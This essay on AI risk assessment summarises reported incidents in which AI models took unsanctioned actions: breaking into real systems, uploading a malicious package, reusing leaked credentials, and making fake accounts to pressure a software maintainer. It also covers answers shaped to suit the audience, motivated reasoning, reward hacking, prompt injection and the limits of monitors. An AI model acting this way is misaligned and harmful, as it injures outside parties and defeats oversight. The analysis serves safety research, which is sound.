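In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reports a similar simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Even so, a hundredfold difference between two figures for Mythos 5.1 suggests that neither can be used like a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which an engineer could apply at different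 plants.

### The break-ins at Anthropic

Anthropic made its assessment after finding four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected to the internet.

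Mythos 5 caused the worst incident. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all of them security companies' automatic scanners. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. Throughout the incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

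In July Anthropic accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it had changed its view. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one item at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified it as real about 1% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 adjusted its answers to suit its audience. Researchers paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When they asked why it was going ahead despite some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Anthropic also examined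 the model's internal activity and found weak signs of unexpressed doubts.

Other results look more like recklessness. Just before the model committed to the upload, researchers added evidence that the system was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the next step about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. When told bluntly that the host was on the public internet, the model did not use that route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

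Reminders also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier. An attacker wouldn't forget the rules after three turns, so this looks more like a system that keeps going because it has already started. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

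Claude Opus 4.7 made a more ordinary mistake. In four runs, it came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it. In replays of one run, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A banner prohibiting access reduced this to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

An internal research model attacked outsiders after its practice target shut down, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. That was partly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. But when researchers let it abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to give up before or during its own break-in, but the command for giving up didn't work.

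Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in the four incidents, and no aim beyond finishing the exercise.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

A similar incident occurred in July 2026 while AISI was testing Mythos 5. This time the internet access was deliberate, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to harm.

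The fake accounts are the clearest sign of strategy in either set of incidents. The project's maintainer reviewed new code before accepting it. This review kept the model from its goal, so the model used the accounts to try to defeat it. At PyPI, Mythos 5 had likewise kept trying to register until it got past the site's checks. It learned from its failed attempts, which layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA) assumes can't happen.

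Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation to find out what would stop the model. They made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work, each adding information that indicated the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 replays.

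A liar would also say one thing and do another, but would have little reason to admit that the attack was harmful just before carrying it out. The researchers suggest that the model's alignment training may work better for answering questions than for long, difficult tasks.

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no clearly invalid argument for thinking the maintainer was real, whereas careless mistakes would have gone in both directions. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they had too little information about the training to be sure.

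Mythos 5 therefore behaved like an attacker towards third parties' safeguards, but there is much less evidence that it was working against its developers' oversight. In that respect it resembled plant operators who bypass an interlock to get the job done. Much of this evidence comes from the model's reasoning and answers, which may not show why it acted.

### Models that chase reward

Training could give a model an aim that safeguards obstruct. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might therefore learn to pursue the score instead of what its developers meant it to measure.

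A model that aims to please a grader would behave best in an evaluation, where grading is most likely. But this aim is narrow, and it leads to harm only where the grader rewards something harmful or the model predicts that it won't be graded.

Anthropic has some evidence that a habit of chasing reward can spread. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 in flawed exercises that encouraged reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend. In a simplified simulation of an attack on another AI company, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested did so. The comparison doesn't show whether the altered version would have held back if it had expected someone to check, so its habit could be reckless or strategic. Reward also doesn't clearly explain Mythos 5's excuses. Mythos 5 argued its way around a constraint in about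 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end, so the training doesn't seem to have encouraged it.

### The case for industrial accidents

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that capable models will often fail incoherently instead of consistently pursuing a wrong aim. They have a model attempt the same task many times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is the error that the attempts have in common, and variance is the scatter between them. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

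incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0, and three models answer it many times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 10 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 or −10, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 or 12, equally often | 64 | 16 | 20% |

The models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

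The background to Anthropic's incidents fits that picture well, and most of it would be familiar to an investigator of refinery explosions. Someone had misconfigured the network, one practice target was set to shut down after 24 hours, and the command for giving up failed in the case where a model tried to use it. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. It released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

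The models' conduct fits less well. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays and its bad arguments all favoured the same conclusion, so its errors were mostly bias. But bias doesn't establish strategy, since a gauge that always reads ten degrees low is also coherent and isn't an attacker. To show strategy, researchers have to change what a model knows about the safeguards, which repeating the same task doesn't do.

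Incoherence is also a proportion of the error rather than an amount. If a model's total error falls from 100 to 10 while its incoherence rises from 20% to 60%, the error due to bias still falls from 80 to 4. Variance can also hide a consistent aim if researchers measure the wrong thing. For example, an intruder who tries a different door each night looks erratic if researchers record only the doors, even though the intruder is after the same thing every time.

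### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Developers use several techniques to align a model, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this depends on the techniques having different weaknesses. Ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but a tenth of the time if their weaknesses were identical.

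They then considered seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- **Debate:** two models argue and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers alter the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty.
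- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the combined results.

For each technique, Dung and Mai judged from published research whether it could fail under each of seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
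| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers won't pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
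| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

The techniques easiest to add to current models share almost all their weaknesses. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of those, so combining these techniques might add little safety. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since they share only the last weakness in the table. But nobody has shown that debate works in practice on a leading model.

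These are judgements about possible failures, not based on probabilities or experiments. Two techniques could share a condition and still fail on different occasions. Some entries are also debatable. For instance, iterated amplification is marked in the table as not prone to pretence or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Only pretence and collusion require a strategic AI system. The other five conditions could defeat several techniques at once even if no model acted strategically, so developers have reason to look for shared weaknesses whichever view of misalignment is right. For example, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the PyPI incident because the monitor too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

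### Agents that leave the checking to others

AI agents working as a team could also become weaker layers of protection if each checks less because the others are there. This could happen without any agent having a hidden aim. Johnston described the same risk among human guards, who may leave a suspicious stranger for another guard to deal with.

A small loss of diligence can cancel the benefit of a second checker, and a large loss can make two checkers worse than one. Suppose an agent alone checks everything and misses 10% of faults. Two such agents checking independently would together miss 1%. But if each checks only a random half of the work because the other is there, each misses 55% of faults and together they miss about 30%, three times as many as one agent alone.

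A developer can measure this kind of dependence much as engineers measure common-cause failures, but only by testing the whole team, because an agent tested alone would still miss just 10%.

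## Which AI hazards call for failure statistics and which for adversarial testing?

A developer with a new AI model can run it on ordinary tasks and count the failures, or pay people to make it fail. Two questions help to decide which kind of test suits a particular hazard:

1. Would the source of harm act differently if it knew about the safeguard?
2. Can it choose its attempts, or repeat them until one works?

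If both answers are no, the past failure rate is a fair guide to the future rate, as it is for a valve. If either is yes, the future rate depends on what the source of the hazard does next, so the developer has to look for the worst case.

The table below applies these questions to seven hazards. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page or email, in the hope that the system follows them. A threat specification describes the attacker that a safeguard must withstand, as a design basis threat does for a nuclear site.

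| Hazard | Would the source act differently if it knew the safeguard? | Can it choose or repeat its attempts? | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual errors | No | No | Failure rate in a random sample of real questions, with a confidence bound |
| Software faults | No | No | Failure rate, and common-cause analysis of what the layers share |
| Accidental data loss by an agent | No | Sometimes, if the agent retries after a block | Failure rate per task, and common-cause analysis |
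| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Worst-case search, and a threat specification |
| Deliberate misuse | Yes | Yes, until the developer bans the user | Threat specification, and the attacker effort that a red team measures |
| Gaming of a reward | Training adapts to the grader without knowing anything | Yes, millions of times | Worst-case search for loopholes in the grader |
| Possibly misaligned model | Unknown | Possibly | Failure rates, experiments that change what the model believes about the safeguards, and a threat specification |

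Factual errors occur almost purely by chance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a statistical rule from the 1950s to analyse errors about arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. If 5% of the examples in a training set occur exactly once, about 5% of new examples will be missing from that set. The model has to guess at those or admit that it doesn't know. Adding a fact-checker doesn't change which facts are missing from the training set.

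Data loss shows why common causes matter. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in one task out of 10,000, and the backup fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the owner permanently loses the files in one task out of ten million. But if the agent also has permission to delete backups, and does so in 5% of the cases where it deletes the wrong files, permanent loss happens about once in 200,000 tasks, or fifty times as often. A developer can find this common cause by checking the agent's permissions.

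An attacker who got the same agent to obey a hidden instruction would have it delete the files and the backups together. The weakness is the same in both cases, so the two questions have to apply to whatever triggers the failure, and one weakness can need two kinds of test.

Reward gaming calls for adversarial testing even though training, unlike an attacker, has no knowledge or aims. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a loophole found in one attempt in 10,000 can become the model's usual behavior. Searching the grader for loopholes before training is therefore more useful than estimating how often an untrained model would find them.

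### One failure in 10,000

Imagine two models that each fail once in 10,000 ordinary uses. Model A always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. Model B fails on any given input once in 10,000 tries.

| | Failures in a million ordinary uses | Failures for someone using the weakest input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | about 100 | every time |
| Model B | about 100 | once in 10,000 tries |

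Sampling ordinary use can't distinguish model A from model B, but they are very different for an attacker. Against model A, random guessing takes 10,000 tries on average to find a bad input, but the attacker can then reuse that input to make the model fail at will and can post it for others to use. Against model B, every failure takes another 10,000 tries on average, which gives the developer plenty of chances to notice.

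Real models fall between these extremes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a specific bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that many seemingly harmless queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, and that the few queries with the highest values often account for most of the risk. To learn how closely a model resembles A or B, a developer can therefore run each test query many times instead of once.

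### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 random trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998,

or about 0.1%. A model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of trials.) Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided version of the same calculation, which gives 0.12%.

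That result is useful but fairly weak evidence about a chance hazard. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses, and bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. We can infer very little from the result about an attacker. Model A would have a 74% chance of passing the 3,000 trials, but would still fail every time for anyone who knew the right input.

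Researchers have found ways to learn more from each trial. Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of each test query, take the ten highest, and extrapolate. The logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Its natural logarithm |
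| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (tested) | 0.0001% | −13.8 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% | −9.2 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | −6.1 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | −4.1 |

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though the test might never have produced one. Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Their forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

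These forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. They suit a large crowd of people who each try something once, but not a person who studies the refusals and uses them to revise the next query.

Nazeri and colleagues use a search to find a lower bound on the failure rate rather than an upper bound. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and gives each possible token a probability, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Their program looks for harmful answers to one prompt and adds up the probabilities of the ones it finds. If it finds three harmful answers, each with a probability of one in a million, the true rate must be at least three in a million, even if the search was biased. Ordinary sampling would almost certainly have missed all three, leaving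 the lower bound at zero. The bound applies only to that prompt, and an attacker would write a different one.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third method, which moves computing effort towards partly written answers that look likely to end badly. The method estimated rare failure rates more efficiently and reliably than plain sampling. It still estimates how often the model fails by itself, which is the right quantity for the hazards in the top rows of the table but not for prompt injection or misuse.

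### Safety, security and defence in depth

These two ways of thinking are usually called safety and security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety work, which tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, from security work, which tries to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Safety researchers have also mostly studied accidents, while security researchers assume an attacker.

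Safety engineers therefore usually minimise the average loss, and security engineers the largest loss an attacker could cause, as in the example of the depot and the port. Qi and colleagues point out that even if a failure would happen by accident only once in a million times, an attacker may be able to exploit it every time. So one successful attack can discredit a defence in a security study, whereas one accident hardly changes a failure rate.

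Calling a hazard a safety or a security problem doesn't settle which evidence it needs. Qi and colleagues put uncontrolled "rogue" AI under safety because the harm falls on the outside world, but such a system might look for gaps in its safeguards as a hacker would. They also describe a grey area of ordinary users who type hostile things into a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016. These users choose what they type but may not persist for long. A forecast like the one by Jones and colleagues could work well for them, at least until one of them posts a prompt that gets past the safeguards.

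The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes defence in depth as a core principle of managing AI risk, though it recommends no particular policy. It defines defence in depth as several "independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that if one fails, others still work. It illustrates this with a Swiss cheese diagram and with measures against infectious disease, such as vaccines, masks and hand-washing. None of these measures is completely effective, but together they greatly reduce infections.

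The comparison between layers of protection and precautions against a virus works well for accidents, because a virus doesn't look for the one person in the room whose mask has slipped. Over months, though, a virus can evolve to evade a vaccine, much as training can produce a model that exploits a weakness in its grader. A human attacker can find a weakness in an afternoon. The definition of layers of protection assumes that the layers are independent, and an attacker tries to undo that independence.

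Elsewhere Bengio and colleagues are careful about the difference. They call content filters very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but describe monitoring and control measures as imperfect, "especially under malicious attacks optimised to make them fail". They report that models' worst-case robustness is improving slowly. In developers' own tests of models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the success rate of prompt injection within ten attempts was falling but still relatively high. Some layers they describe are outside the AI system, such as controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. A jailbreak can't defeat those controls, so they are more likely than a second filter to be independent of the first.

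Bengio and colleagues add that a red team's result can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has. A developer should therefore publish those details with the result, just as an engineer publishes the number of trials alongside a failure rate.

### When the source might be either

Sometimes nobody knows whether a hazard is strategic. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, assume a probability *q* that the attacker is strategic, meaning that he sees the defences and picks the target where he expects to do the most damage. With probability 1 − *q* he picks targets in a fixed pattern regardless of the defences. The expected loss is the average of the two cases, weighted by *q*. Golany and colleagues solved each case separately, but in Shan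 and Zhuang's model the defender has to choose one plan for both.

Shan and Zhuang applied the model to 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million, the amount the government gave those areas in security grants in 2004. They valued each area by its expected property losses, from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno. In one of their cases, an attack on an undefended city always succeeds, each extra million dollars spent on defense cuts the chance of success by about 1%, and a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit New York or Chicago.

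A defender who is sure that the attacker is non-strategic spends everything on those two cities. One who is sure that he is strategic spreads the money over six, until an attack on any of them would do the same expected damage. From the published figures, the expected losses in millions of dollars are:

| Defender's plan | Non-strategic attacker | Strategic attacker | Equal chance of either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
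| Defend New York and Chicago | 7.5 | 57 | 32.3 |
| Spread the money over six cities | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Best plan if *q* is 0.5 | | | 20.5 |

The 57 is San Francisco, which the two-city plan leaves undefended. Wrongly assuming a strategist costs the defender $13 million, and wrongly assuming chance costs $36 million. The two-city plan is better only if

57*q* + 7.5(1 − *q*) < 20.9,

which means that *q* is below 0.27. The defender would have to be at least 73% sure that the attacker is non-strategic. When the chances are equal, the best mixed plan hardly improves on the plan that assumes a strategist, so a precise estimate of *q* would be worth very little.

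That 73% was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's twelve main cases. The threshold stayed above 58% when they varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, but they say it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. They assume that the defender knows the non-strategic attacker's pattern and that both sides agree on how much each city is worth. They also acknowledge that game-theoretic models can be hard to apply to problems of realistic size.

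The same calculation applies to AI, though the percentages don't. A developer who can review only some of an agent's work could review the kinds of task where failures have been most common, or spread the reviews so that every dangerous kind of task gets some. If the model turns out to be strategic, it could exploit a dangerous kind of task that the first plan leaves unreviewed. The choice depends on how much harm the largest gap allows and how many more ordinary failures the developer would miss by closing it.

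### Hazards that change class

The answers to the two questions can change. A flaw that nobody can find cheaply behaves like a chance fault until someone automates the search, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it turned months of expert work into a program that costs a few hundred dollars to run. Models can also change. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which is one ability a strategic system would need. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026) says that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and had tried to evade detection, although Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents.

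Developers can watch for signs that a hazard is adapting. Suppose 200 harmful requests a month get past a model's safeguards, and the developer adds a filter that stops 90% of a recorded sample of them. If the source of the requests doesn't adapt, about 20 a month will keep getting through. If the number drops to 20 and then climbs back to 150 while total traffic stays level, the source is probably adapting.

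It could also be an innocent change in how people use the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a shift in inputs can make rare failures much more common, whether an attacker causes the shift or it happens incidentally. To help tell the two apart, the developer should look at which inputs are getting through, since new users tend to raise new subjects, while an attacker is more likely to raise the old subject in a new form. For a hazard where one success would be a disaster, the developer should not wait for this evidence but assume an attacker from the start.

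### The cost of each mistake

Treating an adversary's actions as random makes a system look far safer than it is, and with model A the error is a factor of 10,000. Both analysts and institutions make this mistake. Qi and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration, which already had a framework for managing safety risks, had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that medical device manufacturers considered cybersecurity. They also found that Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models uses the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, but it fits their complaint that such reports seldom discuss models' vulnerability to attack systematically.

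An engineer who thinks only about attackers may make the opposite mistake, which is easier to miss, and reject a simple safeguard because a determined person could get around it. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes files 100 times in a million tasks, and a confirmation step would prevent 90 of those deletions. An attacker using prompt injection might get past the step every time. If the developer drops it for that reason, users lose files 90 more times per million tasks and are no safer from attack. Qi and colleagues cite a study of image recognition in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made the system much more robust to ordinary image corruption.

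Assuming an attacker for every hazard also uses up testing effort and annoys honest users. The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers was very hard to jailbreak, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic. That refusal rate might be acceptable for stopping help with a biological weapon, but not for preventing wrong dates in history essays. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a way to score estimates of rare failures that lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. A developer could penalize underestimates heavily for weapons and lightly for history essays.

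*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends red-teaming and monitoring for both accidental failures and vulnerabilities to attack. The developer then has two results, for example that the system fails in one of 10,000 ordinary tasks and that it takes four hours of expert work to make it fail at will. It is best to report these separately, because combining them into one rate would require knowing what share of use comes from attackers, and that share is likely to rise as soon as an attack works.
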